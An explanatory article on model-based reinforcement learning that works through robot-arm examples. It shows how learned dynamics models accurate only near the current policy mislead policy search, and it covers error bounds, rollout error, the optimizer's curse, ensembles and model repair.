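# Policy search with a learned model that is accurate only near the current policy

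## What does it mean to search for a better policy inside a learned model?

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns how to act by trying actions and receiving a numerical reward for what follows, without being told the right action in advance. Running many trials on a physical machine is often impractical, yet Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen (2015), in *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control*, point out that many methods need thousands of trials even on problems with few variables and fairly gentle physics. Model-based reinforcement learning tries to reduce the number of trials by using the data the agent already has to fit a model of how its environment responds to actions. The agent then does much of its trial and error inside the model, where mistakes use only computing time.

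The model's training data come from what the agent has already done, but searching for a better policy requires considering behaviour the agent has not yet tried.

### An arm that does the job passably

Suppose a robot arm has to pick up a cup and set it on a shelf, and it already succeeds six times in ten. At each step the arm is in some state (the angles and speeds of its joints and the position of the cup) and takes an action (a command to the motors). The environment then moves to a new state, and the arm receives a reward of 1 if the cup is on the shelf and 0 otherwise.

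A policy, written π, is a rule that gives, for each state, the probabilities of the available actions. The current policy is the one the arm runs now, and it has also collected the data for the model. Its return is the expected sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. No reward exceeds 1, so no return exceeds 1/(1−γ), which is also roughly the number of steps that matter. With γ = 0.99, the maximum return is 100. An arm that gets the cup onto the shelf at step 40 and leaves it there gets a return of 0.99⁴⁰ × 100, or about 67. If the current policy does this in six out of ten tries and gets no reward in the other four, J(π) is about 40.

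Return measures how good a whole policy is, but judging its individual choices requires finer quantities. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) give the standard ones in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*. The value of a state, V, is the expected return from that state onwards under the policy. Q is the expected return from taking a given action in that state and then following the policy. The advantage of an action, Q − V, is how much better it is than the policy's average choice in that state. Suppose the gripper is around the cup, and the policy squeezes firmly half the time and gently half the time. If a firm squeeze leads to an expected return of 50 and a gentle one to 30, then V is 40 and the advantages are +10 and −10.

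With exact values for these numbers, improving the policy would be easy. The policy improvement theorem, which Gammelli and colleagues state, guarantees that a new policy is at least as good as the old one if in every state it picks an action whose Q (under the old policy) is no lower than V. Always squeezing firmly would therefore be no worse than the old policy. In practice, we have only estimates of Q, and when they come from a learned model, the theorem no longer guarantees anything about the real arm.

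### Measuring a change of policy

This literature often uses two measures of how far a new policy, such as "always squeeze firmly", is from the current one. One is total variation distance, which adds up the absolute differences between the two policies' probabilities for each action and halves the sum. If the current policy chooses firm and gentle with probabilities (0.5, 0.5) and a new one with (0.9, 0.1), the differences are 0.4 and 0.4, so the distance is 0.4. Even if we coupled the two policies so that they agreed as often as possible, they would choose differently 40% of the time. The distance ranges from 0 (identical policies) to 1 (no action in common).

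KL divergence is the expected logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities. For the same pair, it is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37, with the new policy first and about 0.51 with the current policy first, so the order matters. KL also has no upper limit. If the new policy never squeezes gently, the total variation distance is only 0.5, but the KL divergence with the current policy first is infinite, because the current policy sometimes takes an action that the new one never takes.

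Theorems about model-based search are often easier to state in total variation, whereas practitioners tend to measure KL. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) do both in *When to Trust Your Model* and connect the two measures with Pinsker's inequality, by which total variation is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. In the example, this bound is √(0.37/2) ≈ 0.43, just above the true total variation of 0.4. A search may change the policy by at most α, and the policies within that limit form the trust region.

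### The loop

The basic procedure has four steps, and it repeats.

1. Run the current policy in the real environment and record each state, action, reward and next state.
2. Fit a transition model to the record: a function that predicts the next state, or its probability distribution, from a state and an action.
3. Search in the model for a policy with a higher predicted return, Ĵ.
4. Replace the current policy with the result, or refuse to.

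The second step is where the model becomes local. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, begin with the case of a few discrete states, where fitting is mere counting: of all the times the agent took this action in this state, what fraction led to each next state? For an action that the agent has never taken there, their formula spreads the probability evenly over all states, a placeholder with no information in it. An arm has too many states for a table, so engineers train a neural network instead. A common objective is the KL divergence between the real distribution of next states and the model's, averaged over the states and actions that the data-collecting policy visits. (Nobody knows the real distribution, but minimising this quantity amounts to making the recorded next states as probable as possible under the model.)

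If the current policy always moves the cup slowly, fast swings contribute nothing to the average error, so the network can be very wrong about them without raising its training loss. A locally accurate model has small error on the states and actions that the current policy visits, but its error elsewhere may be large.

The search in step 3 uses rollouts, which are sequences of states and actions produced by running a policy on the real arm or in the model. A rollout in the model starts from some state, draws an action from the candidate policy, uses the model to predict the next state, and repeats. Ĵ is the average total discounted reward of many such rollouts. Each predicted state becomes the input to the next prediction. According to Deisenroth and colleagues, long predictions therefore often leave the range of the training data, and from there on they are "essentially arbitrary", although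 this can't be seen from the output of a model that predicts only a single next state.

Many published algorithms have no option to reject a new policy in step 4. In the algorithm of Deisenroth and colleagues, the agent optimises a controller in the model, applies it to the real system, adds the new data to the old and starts again. Even a bad controller is of some use, because its failure supplies data exactly where the model was wrong. This approach is reasonable with a cheap arm and a plastic cup, but not where a single bad run can break something. Janner and colleagues describe a more cautious version, in which the search maximises the predicted return minus a penalty for model error and policy change, and keeps the current policy if no candidate scores higher after the penalty.

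### Training in the model, or planning at the moment of action

Broadly, planning is any computation that uses a model to produce or improve a policy; *Dyna-H* (2011) defines it in nearly those words. Planning can use the model at two different times, and Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) call the two kinds background planning and decision-time planning in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*.

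In background planning, the arm practises in the model between real trials to learn a new policy. When it faces a real cup, it applies that policy without using the model.

In decision-time planning, the arm uses the model to plan while the cup is in front of it. The usual form is model-predictive control, in which the arm plans a short sequence of actions, executes the first part, observes the result, and plans again. *LaLa-World* (2026) describes this as imagining the outcomes of several candidate sequences and selecting the one that brings a cup closest to where it should be. The candidates often come from the cross-entropy method, which *DexLatentWorld* (2026) describes for robot hands and grippers. The planner draws many action sequences from a probability distribution, scores each by its predicted outcome, refits the distribution to the best-scoring sequences, and draws again.

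When a planner scores short action sequences, it needs an estimate of the rewards that come after they end. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias, 2026) builds on a planner that scores a sequence of H actions by adding the discounted sum of the H predicted rewards to γᴴ times a learned estimate of the final state's value. The paper's default for H is three, so the model only has to be accurate for three steps, but the value estimate has to account for all later rewards, and it is also learned from limited data.

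Background planning produces a complete policy that one can test, and reject if necessary, before it controls the arm. A decision-time planner makes a new choice in every state, so there is no single point at which to reject its policy. However, it starts each plan from a state the arm has actually reached, so prediction errors can accumulate only over the length of one plan. The planner and its model together also map states to actions, and Gammelli and colleagues explicitly allow a policy to take the form of a search. J therefore applies to it as it does to any other policy, and one can ask the same question of both.

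### What counts as success

Let π be the current policy and π′ the one that the search proposes. The search has succeeded if

J(π′) > J(π),

and its predicted return Ĵ(π′) does not appear in the condition. Suppose the model predicts that a faster swing puts the cup on the shelf at step 20 in nine tries out of ten, for a predicted return of 74. If the real arm manages it seven times in ten, the true return is 57. The prediction was far too high and the search still succeeded, because the arm was earning 40 before. If the real arm manages it four times in ten, the return is 33 and the arm would have done better to keep its old habit.

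A little algebra shows where the risk sits:

J(π′) − J(π) = [Ĵ(π′) − Ĵ(π)] − [Ĵ(π′) − J(π′)] + [Ĵ(π) − J(π)]

The true gain is the predicted gain, minus the amount by which the model overestimates the new policy, plus the amount by which it overestimates the current one. Suppose the model values the current policy at 42 and the new one at 74, a predicted gain of 32. With seven successes in ten, the model overestimates the new policy by 17 and the current one by 2, so the true gain is 17. With four in ten, it overestimates the new policy by 41, and the true change is a loss of 7.

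Before it tries π′, the arm can estimate every term except how far the model overrates the new policy. It computes both predicted returns in the model, and it can compare Ĵ(π) with experience because it has run the current policy. The simulation lemma, a standard result, bounds this overestimate in terms of the model's error, and a trust region is an attempt to keep it small. The search itself tends to increase the overestimate because, as Gammelli and colleagues warn, an optimiser will naturally settle on inaccuracies that give a high predicted performance. This is called model exploitation.

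### From mazes to robot hands

An early example is Dyna, which Richard Sutton introduced in 1990. A Dyna agent alternated between real steps and hypothetical ones from a learned model, and applied the same learning rule to both. In *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, Sutton tested it on a maze of six by nine cells with a reward only at the goal. With 100 hypothetical steps for every real one, the agent had generally found the shortest path by its fourth trip. An agent with no model learned far more slowly. The 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning* reports that on a different maze task, Dyna needed 62,000 steps of experience and Q-learning, which uses no model, needed 531,000, though Dyna used about six times as much computation.

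Sutton also ran a test in which a shortcut opened after 3,000 steps. Only the agent with a bonus for actions it had not tried in a long time found the shortcut. The other two kept to the long route, which their experience covered well. An agent whose model is accurate only along its usual path can miss real improvements as well as predict false ones.

Those experiments used tables and a small world. PILCO (Deisenroth and Rasmussen, 2011) took model-based policy search to continuous control with very little data, by averaging its predictions over the many models that the data leave plausible. Guided policy search instead improves individual trajectories and then transfers the behaviour to a general policy, as Boyalakuntla and colleagues summarise it. A 2014 version did this with unknown dynamics, using a model that is accurate only near the current trajectory. Janner and colleagues describe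 Dual Policy Iteration (2018) as one of the methods that bound the gap between real and predicted return and keep the search in a trust region around a reference policy. Their own method, model-based policy optimisation (2019), leaves the policy unconstrained and limits the length of model rollouts instead.

Recent work on robots mostly plans in world models, which compress camera images or other observations into a compact internal state and predict how that state will change. Boyalakuntla and colleagues trained a planner entirely in simulation, then ran it without further training on a seven-jointed industrial arm that had to fit a wrench onto a nut. It succeeded more often than its predecessor on the nut size from training and on two new ones. These models are larger than Sutton's tables but still local. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a survey, notes that they can overfit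 to the tasks and robot bodies in their training data. Some planners now guard against this, such as the one in *Expert-Play Contouring Control* (2026), which moves the robot as fast as it can along a path learned from human demonstrations while keeping the predicted rollout close to that path.

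## How does a small error in the model become a large error in predicted return?

Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh proved the simulation lemma in 2002 as part of an analysis of exploration. The lemma bounds the gap between a single policy's real and predicted returns in terms of the model's one-step error.

### The lemma for one policy

For a fixed policy π, let P be the real distribution of the next state when the arm follows π from a given state, and P̂ the model's distribution. The model's error on that step is the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions, which is twice their total variation distance. If the real gripper drops the cup on 1% of steps and the model's gripper never drops it, the probabilities are (0.99, 0.01) and (1, 0), and the sum is 0.02. The lemma assumes that this sum is at most ε_T in every state. For now, we also assume that the model's rewards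 are exact.

The value of a state is its immediate reward plus γ times the average value of the next state, and this holds in the model too:

V(s) = r(s) + γ E_P[V(s′)]

V̂(s) = r(s) + γ E_P̂[V̂(s′)]

Subtract the second line from the first, and add and subtract γ E_P̂[V(s′)]:

V(s) − V̂(s) = γ (E_P[V(s′)] − E_P̂[V(s′)]) + γ E_P̂[V(s′) − V̂(s′)]

The difference in round brackets is the cost of getting this one step wrong. The model can misplace at most ε_T/2 of the probability, because whatever it takes from some next states it gives to others. Values lie between 0 and 1/(1−γ), so the worst it can do is move that probability between a worthless state and a perfect one. With the γ in front, this costs at most γε_T/(2(1−γ)). The other term is the value error that already exists at the next state, discounted once. If D is the largest value error in any state, then

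D ≤ γε_T/(2(1−γ)) + γD,

and solving for D gives the lemma:

|J(π) − Ĵ(π)| ≤ γε_T / (2(1−γ)²)

The squared horizon is easiest to see without discounting. Over a task of H steps, the corresponding bound is ε_T H(H−1)/4. There are H(H−1)/2 pairs of an earlier and a later step, and in each pair, a model error at the earlier step can change the predicted reward at the later step by at most ε_T/2. Discounting replaces H with 1/(1−γ), so the model can make errors at roughly 1/(1−γ) steps, and each error can affect up to 1/(1−γ) of reward. The factor of γ in the numerator is there because a wrong transition first affects reward at the next step.

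An error in the rewards is much less serious than an error in the transitions. If the model's rewards are off by up to ε_R, the bound grows by ε_R/(1−γ). This has only one factor of the horizon, 1/(1−γ), because a wrong reward doesn't change the arm's predicted motion.

With γ = 0.99 and a model error of 0.02, as with the gripper, the lemma bounds the error in predicted return by 99. This rules out almost nothing, because the return always lies between 0 and 100.

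### Counting what has not yet gone wrong

The derivation counts a new error at every step, even on rollouts that have already gone wrong. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, remove this double counting by tracking the overlap between two distributions. The overlap is the sum over states of the smaller of the two probabilities, which equals 1 minus half the sum of their absolute differences.

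Suppose the real arm and the simulated one start in the same state, so that the overlap is 1. Wherever both are in the same state, their next-state distributions share at least 1 − ε_T/2 of their probability, so the overlap after t steps is at least (1 − ε_T/2)ᵗ. For ε_T = 0.02, the overlap is at least 0.37 at step 100 and 0.13 at step 200. Adding up the errors instead would give a summed difference of tε_T, which is 2 at step 100, the maximum for any two distributions, and an impossible 4 at step 200.

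The overlapping probability earns the same reward in both environments, and the rest can cost at most 1 per step. Summing over all steps gives

|J(π) − Ĵ(π)| ≤ 1/(1−γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2)),

where the reward function is again exact. At γ = 0.99 the two bounds compare as follows.

| Summed error per step, ε_T | Original bound | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.002 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
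| 0.02 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.2 | 990 | 90.8 |

The original lemma is the linear approximation to the tight bound for very small errors, so the two nearly agree in the top rows. The squared horizon therefore applies only while the model's mistakes are rare compared with 1−γ. Beyond that point, most rollouts go wrong well before the discount would have ended them, so further model error adds less and less to the error in predicted return.

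Nobody can improve the tight bound without further assumptions, because Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches it exactly. The case has two states, which we can call "cup on the shelf", with a reward of 1 at every step, and "cup on the floor", with a reward of 0. In the real environment, the arm never leaves the state it starts in. In the model, a cup on the shelf has a probability of ε_T/2 of falling at each step. With ε_T = 0.02, the true return from the shelf is 100 and the predicted return is 50.3, so the error is 49.7. Swapping the two environments gives an error of the same size in the more dangerous direction, because the model then predicts a return of 100 for a policy whose true return is about 50.

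One can read a discount factor of 0.99 as a 1% chance, at every step, that the task ends and no more reward arrives. A model error of ε_T acts like an additional ε_T/2 chance per step that the task ends. In the example, the two chances together come to 1.99% per step, which reduces the number of steps that matter from 100 to about 50.

### Following the model's best policy

So far the policy has been the same in both environments. A search, though, returns whichever policy scores highest in the model. Call it π̂, let π* be the policy that is truly best, and let B be the bound on the difference between real and predicted return. Then

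J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)]

The middle bracket is never positive, because no policy has a higher return than π̂ in the model. Each of the other two is at most B, so the loss is at most 2B. One B bounds how much the model underestimates the return of the best policy, and the other bounds how much it overestimates the return of π̂.

With an error of 0.002 at γ = 0.99, the arm would lose at most 18 of a possible 100 by following the model's best policy. With 0.02 it could lose 99.5. This argument needs B to hold for π̂, a policy that nobody had chosen when the data came in. (Optimising against the model also tends to push the actual loss towards such limits.)

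### When being slightly wrong is nearly right

Total variation is a harsh measure for physical systems because it ignores how close a wrong prediction is. Suppose the real arm puts the cup down exactly 300 mm from the wall and the model predicts 301 mm, with no randomness in either. The two distributions share no state, so the summed difference is 2 and the tight bound is 99, the same as if the model had predicted that the cup would land on the floor.

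Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, use the Wasserstein distance instead, which is the smallest average distance over which one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other. For the misplaced cup it is 1 mm. Their bound also needs a Lipschitz constant, K, which is the largest factor by which one step can stretch the distance between two states. If the model is off by at most Δ on any single step, then after n steps of a fixed action sequence it is off by at most

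Δ (1 + K + K² + … + Kⁿ⁻¹)

With Δ = 1 mm and K = 0.9, the error never reaches 10 mm, however long the rollout. After 50 steps, it can reach 50 mm with K = 1 and 1.16 metres with K = 1.1. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) derives the same three regimes for models that predict in a compressed internal state. In the version by Asadi and colleagues, K can be the constant of the model or of the real environment, whichever is smaller, so a stable environment limits the error even if the model's constant is large.

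The corresponding bound on the value error is γK_RΔ/((1−γ)(1−γK)), where K_R limits how fast the reward changes with distance. It requires γK < 1. If K = 1, the bound again grows with the square of the horizon, 1/(1−γ). At γ = 0.99, lowering K from 1 to 0.9 makes the bound about eleven times smaller.

Asadi and colleagues prove this for an environment with only one action, so the policy cannot react to the state. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) covers deterministic policies that do react, and replaces K with L_f(1 + L_π), where L_f is the stretch of the dynamics and L_π measures how sharply the action changes with the state. At γ = 0.99 this product has to stay below about 1.01, so with L_f = 0.9, any policy with L_π above 0.12 breaks the condition. That seems too strict for good controllers. An arm that corrects its course when it drifts reduces small errors, but in the formula every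 reaction adds stretch.

### What rollouts do in practice

Theory does not determine which regime a real model will be in. In *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022) trained neural networks on an artificial linear system whose stability they could set. When the system damped disturbances strongly, prediction error settled at a steady level after a few steps instead of multiplying. The error got worse quickly as the system approached instability, and for unstable systems it grew too fast to plot. More random noise raised the error without making it diverge any sooner, and changing the network's size and depth had little effect. On simulated robots the errors often levelled off too, but usually only after the predictions had become useless for control.

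They concluded that the environment's own dynamics matter more than the choice of model. Newer measurements suggest that the model matters more than that. *SmallWorlds* (2025) compared several world models on the same tasks. MoSim's error was relatively low over short horizons but grew exponentially over long ones, while the error of three other models changed much less. The environment also mattered, since on a task with a spinning object the error fell over time, probably because the object came to rest.

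Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, gives the most detailed numbers, for a model of a four-legged robot controlled 50 times a second. Singh trained some copies of the model to predict each step from the true previous state, and others on their own predictions over eight steps. On held-out recordings, the copies trained on true states had 10% less error one step ahead, but 1.5 times as much error as the others at 24 steps, twice as much at 100 and five times as much at 368. Choosing by one-step accuracy would therefore have favored the copies that were worse at long predictions. After 100 steps, or two seconds, their joint angles were off by 7.0 degrees, compared with 3.4 for the others.

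Singh also measured whether a small error in the model's internal state grows or shrinks under identical commands. It grew at a rate of 0.61 per second in the model trained on one step and shrank at 1.38 per second in the model trained on 32 steps. Over a two-second rollout, the one-step model multiplies an early error by about 3.4, while the 32-step model cuts it to about 6%. These rates correspond to a K of only about 1.01 and 0.97 per step, a difference that is easy to miss when predicting one step ahead.

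However, a model whose errors shrink can still be inaccurate. Of 17 simulators that did worse at 100 steps than a forecast of no change, 15 had errors that shrank or held steady. The robot developers' released model had low error even though its small errors grew, perhaps because it had about 750 times as much training data. All of Singh's recordings came from simulations of one robot trotting on flat ground.

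The network's design can also limit how fast errors grow. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) found that predicted states for a simulated running robot began to blow up after around ten steps. The predictions stayed bounded when they normalised the network's hidden features, which caps how far the predicted state can move in one step. They also ended rollouts when an ensemble's disagreement got too high, and with both changes they could use rollouts of 64 to 512 steps on most of their tasks. The cap guarantees only that the error grows no faster than linearly, so the predictions can still be wrong.

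### Small error everywhere

All the worst-case bounds above assume a limit on the model's error in every state. Luo and colleagues object that such a limit is hard to achieve or even to assess, since training minimises the average error over the data. A locally accurate model is far from meeting the assumption. Suppose its summed error is 0.002 on the slow movements that the arm has practised and 0.2 on fast swings. The lemma's bound depends on the larger error, so it limits the error in return only to 90.8, even for a policy that never swings fast.

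For that slow policy, the limit is far too pessimistic. *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (2026) gives an exact formula in place of a bound:

J(π) − Ĵ(π) = (1/(1−γ)) × the average of b over the states and actions that π visits in reality

Here b is the value error that the model introduces at a single step, which is the reward error plus γ(E_P[V̂(s′)] − E_P̂[V̂(s′)]). The average discounts later visits. In the example of the cup on the shelf, the model's value is 50.3 for the shelf and 0 for the floor, so b is 0.99 × 0.01 × 50.3, or about 0.497. Multiplying by 100 gives the gap of 49.7. States that the policy never reaches contribute nothing.

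Local accuracy is therefore enough, in principle, to predict the return of the current policy. Luo and colleagues bound the prediction error in terms of the average KL divergence on the data. Their bound still grows with the square of the horizon, and at γ = 0.99 it guarantees an error below 10 only if the average KL divergence is under about 5 × 10⁻⁷ per step. Training a model to match the distribution of whole transitions can make the model term linear in the horizon. But such a bound is hardly needed for the current policy, because the arm's return under that policy is already known from experience.

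For a new policy, the average covers the states that policy visits. Suppose it spends 1% of its discounted time on fast swings, where the summed error is 0.2. Those swings alone can shift the predicted return by up to 9.9, as much as the original lemma allows for an error of 0.002 in every state. If it spends 10% of its discounted time on them, the limit is 99. The formula also shows that a model can be wrong about both policies and still rank them correctly. If it overestimates both returns by 20, for example, the predicted gain is exact. With a locally accurate model, though, there is no reason to expect the two errors to match when only one policy keeps to the practised movements.

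*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) gives a bound on the return error that grows in proportion to a coverage constant, κ. This constant is the largest factor by which any policy under consideration visits a state and action more often than they appear in the data. If fast swings make up one in a thousand recorded steps and one in ten of the new policy's steps, κ is at least 100. If the recordings contain no fast swings but the new policy makes them, no finite κ exists and the bound gives no guarantee.

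## Why does a planner do worse in reality than the model's average error suggests?

Engineers usually judge a transition model by its average error on held-out recorded steps. Even when that error is low, the model can mislead a planner for two separate reasons. First, the planner picks the candidate with the highest predicted return, which favors candidates whose returns the model overestimates. This selection effect would inflate the chosen candidate's predicted return even if every candidate stayed within the recorded states. Second, the new policy visits states that the recordings hardly cover, where the model may be far less accurate. This distribution shift would matter even if there were only one candidate.

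### Ten equally good plans

Suppose the arm has ten plans for shelving the cup, each with a true return of 40. The model scores each plan with an independent, normally distributed error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5. The highest of ten such errors is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above zero, so the top score averages about 47.7, which is 7.7 above the plan's true return. With 100 plans the average top score is 52.5, and with 1,000 it is 56.2, although the model is no less accurate.

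*Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the general rule that the overestimate equals the size of the noise times a factor that grows with the number of candidates. Economists call the same effect in auctions the winner's curse. In classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, the average winning bid was $10.01. In optimisation it is usually called the optimizer's curse, which *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) credits to Smith and Winkler (2006) and derives from Jensen's inequality. Here, the inequality means that the average of the highest score can't be lower than the highest of the average scores.

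The plan with the highest predicted return tends to earn less than predicted, but it can still be better than a plan picked at random. Suppose the true returns of the ten plans also vary around 40, with a standard deviation of 5. On average, half of any lead in the scores is then real. The highest-scoring plan has an average score of 50.9 and an average true return of 45.4, compared with 40 for a random plan.

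The arm loses by planning only if the model's errors are larger for some candidate plans than for others. Suppose one slow plan has a true return of 40 and the model predicts it exactly. Ten fast swings each have a true return of 30, and the model predicts their returns with errors of standard deviation 10. About 82% of the time, at least one fast swing has a predicted return above 40, so the arm follows a fast swing and gets 30 instead of 40.

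### Leaving the recorded states

The errors should differ in this way because the model is trained on recordings of the current policy. The model from before has a summed error of 0.002 on slow movements and 0.2 on fast ones. If one recorded step in a thousand is fast, its average error on the recordings is 0.0022. For a new policy that swings fast on one step in ten, the same model's average error is 0.022, ten times higher. Testing on held-out recordings doesn't show this increase, because they contain the same mix of movements as the training data.

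*Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* (Kurutach, Clavera et al., 2018) distinguishes this problem from ordinary overfitting. Regularisation and cross-validation protect a model's accuracy on data like its training data, but policy search moves toward regions where such data are scarce. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) describes the same problem in planners that adjust an action sequence by following the model's gradient, since nothing keeps the sequence close to the demonstrations that trained the model. Its remedy is to keep retraining the model on corrected versions of the planner's own trajectories.

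Distribution shift and selection make each other worse. The model tends to make its largest errors on the candidates farthest from the data, so those candidates are also the most likely to be wrongly ranked first.

### When the model reverses a ranking

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks one policy strictly above another when their true order is the reverse. The definition depends on ranking because an error that inflates every policy's value equally doesn't change which policy the planner chooses.

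By this definition, exploitation is almost unavoidable. The paper proves that, with finite numbers of states and actions, any set containing a policy and all small enough variations on it also contains a reversed pair, unless the model orders all the policies exactly as reality does, or either the model or reality gives every policy the same return. The proof compares the directions in which a small change of policy raises J and Ĵ. If these directions differ at some policy, some small step raises one return and lowers the other, so the policies before and after that step are a reversed pair. If the directions agree everywhere, the orderings are identical.

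A trust region is a set of this kind, so keeping the search near the current policy can't rule out reversals, though it may keep them small. The paper also bounds their size. Call a reversal larger than ε if one policy's return is more than ε higher in reality and the other's is more than ε higher in the model. If the summed error is at most 0.02 for every state and action, no reversal is larger than 10 when 1/(1−γ) is at most about 37. At γ = 0.99, the guarantee excludes only reversals larger than 49.7, the same as Lobel and Parr's tight bound.

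### A longer search and a worse plan

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, tracked exploitation by executing a planner's plan after every round of its search. In one of their tasks, Wall, an agent must go through a door into the next room. The planner used the cross-entropy method with 300 action sequences per round and favored those predicted to end closest to the goal. Over 148 problems, the plan succeeded 56% of the time after 11 rounds and 39% after 30, even though its predicted distance from the goal kept shrinking. After 60 rounds, it succeeded 28% of the time.

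They also executed 50 candidates from a single round to measure how much of the predicted difference in score between two candidates carried over to reality. On average, 85% did at round 10, but only 44% did at round 20, probably because the candidates become similar in true quality as the search narrows, so the model's errors have a larger effect on their ranking.

Some of the failing plans used larger actions than any in the training data. On Wall, the final plan failed 52% of the problems that an earlier round had solved, and limiting actions to the recorded range reduced this to 37%. On a task in which a robot arm moves a cube, the figure was 16% with or without the limit. Only 3% of the actions on that task had been outside the range, so the planner was combining familiar actions into sequences that the model predicted incorrectly.

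On Wall, Tian and colleagues traced the problem to the training data. The agent moves two units per unit of action in the video frames but only one in the stored positions. The model learned both rates, although its validation error was normal, and the mismatch led the search to choose actions that were too large. After fine-tuning on corrected positions, the final plans succeeded 82% of the time. Of 13 combinations of model, task and planner, six lost at most 8% of the problems they had solved earlier in the search.

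### Many models instead of one

Kurutach and colleagues had seen the same pattern in whole policies. When they trained a policy for a simulated swimming robot inside a single neural network model, its predicted return rose while its real return fell. Their answer, model-ensemble trust-region policy optimisation (ME-TRPO), uses several models at once:

1. Run the current policy for 3,000 real steps (6,000 for a humanoid robot) and train several networks on all the data so far. The networks differ only in their initial weights and in the order in which they see the data.
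2. Produce rollouts of 100 or 200 steps, picking one of the networks at random to predict each step.
3. Update the policy with trust-region policy optimisation, an existing method that limits the KL divergence of each update, here to 0.01.
4. After every five updates, compute the policy's return in each network separately. Continue as long as more than 70% of the networks predict an improvement. If the policy keeps failing this test for 25 updates, stop and collect new real data.

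With five networks, the rule requires at least four to predict an improvement, so an improvement that only one network predicts because of its own error is not enough.

On six simulated robots, ME-TRPO matched the best model-free methods while using about 100 times fewer environment steps. Performance kept improving as the ensemble grew from one network to 5, 10 and 20, most clearly on the harder robots. But training took a lot of computation, about 10 hours for the swimmer and 110 for a four-legged robot on one graphics card of the time.

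Picking a network at random for each step of a rollout was the most robust way to use the ensemble across the robots. Taking the mean or median of the networks' predictions did not prevent overfitting, probably because the average is itself a model that can be exploited. Using the same network for a whole rollout also allowed overfitting.

Kurutach and colleagues also tried replacing the vote with a perfect test, the policy's real return. This was not the best stopping rule, because it ended training so early that the policy explored little, which made the next model poor.

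ME-TRPO's trust region limits each update to 0.01 from the previous policy, but it does not keep the policy close to the data. A long series of updates can move the policy far from the one that collected the data, and only the vote among the networks ends the series.

### Errors that every member shares

Networks with different starting points agree where the data determine the answer and tend to differ where the data don't. Their disagreement can therefore reveal uncertainty due to sparse data, but not a mistake that all the networks make.

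In the example of the ten equal plans, suppose the error is the sum of a part common to all networks, with standard deviation 3, and a part specific to each network, with standard deviation 4, which gives the total standard deviation of 5. Averaging the scores of five networks reduces the standard deviation of the specific part to 1.8 and that of the total to 3.5. The best-looking plan is then overrated by 5.4 instead of 7.7. With infinitely many networks it would still be overrated by 4.6, and this remaining error could not be detected from the networks' disagreement.

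Ensemble members usually train on the same data, and some share layers. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) reports that the five predictors in one world model for a four-legged robot all work from a single shared state network. When Tian and colleagues penalised plans on which five predictors disagreed, success on Wall rose from 39% to 61%, but correcting the data raised it to 82%. The retrained predictors probably learned from the same faulty positions, in which case the ensemble could not have exposed the fault. A different check reached 76%. It used a small network to infer the actions from the predicted states, and penalised plans whose actions didn't match.

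Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, show that an ensemble's members can agree more closely even as their predictions get worse. They trained three predictors on a task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block, then made the floor slippery. The error in the block's predicted position rose to 2.79 times its normal level, while disagreement among the predictors fell to 0.77 times its normal level. A change of lighting, which has no effect on the physics, raised the disagreement more than any change in friction did. The predictors used the block's position but ignored how it had responded to earlier pushes, which would have revealed the change in friction. Khan and Šiljak conclude that a more diverse ensemble of the same design would not help. Their test changes the environment, which a planner's search doesn't do, but the explanation applies to any information that all members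 ignore.

Disagreement among predictors is also least reliable away from the data, where a planner most needs it. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) measured how well the disagreement of five predictors ranked their errors. The rank correlation was 0.678 near the data of the policy that had performed the task, but only 0.027 under random actions (1 would be a perfect ranking, and 0 would be no relationship).

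Long rollouts cause another problem in models that predict a compressed internal state. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, started 50-step rollouts from unfamiliar states in one widely used design. The predictions drifted back towards familiar states, where the real robot would not have gone. Disagreement shrank as they drifted, but the error stayed high. When the familiar states also had high reward, as they often do after successful training, the model overestimated the return.

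### Repairing the model

Methods that learn from fixed data often penalise uncertain predictions, which keeps the policy away from regions where the model is inaccurate. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, instead try to correct the model in those regions, using human judgements about what is physically possible. A person judges which of two predicted transitions is more realistic, and training raises the probability that the model gives to that transition relative to the other. The person must judge realism, because someone judging success at the task might prefer a robot that reaches its goal by passing through a wall.

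RENEW asks questions where three copies of the model disagree most. On mazes of 10 by 10 cells, the original model predicted 87.6% of transitions correctly. After 1,600 answers, accuracy rose to 97.2% with RENEW and 93.2% with questions from randomly picked states. On a box-pushing puzzle, RENEW's questions improved the model, while random questions made it worse.

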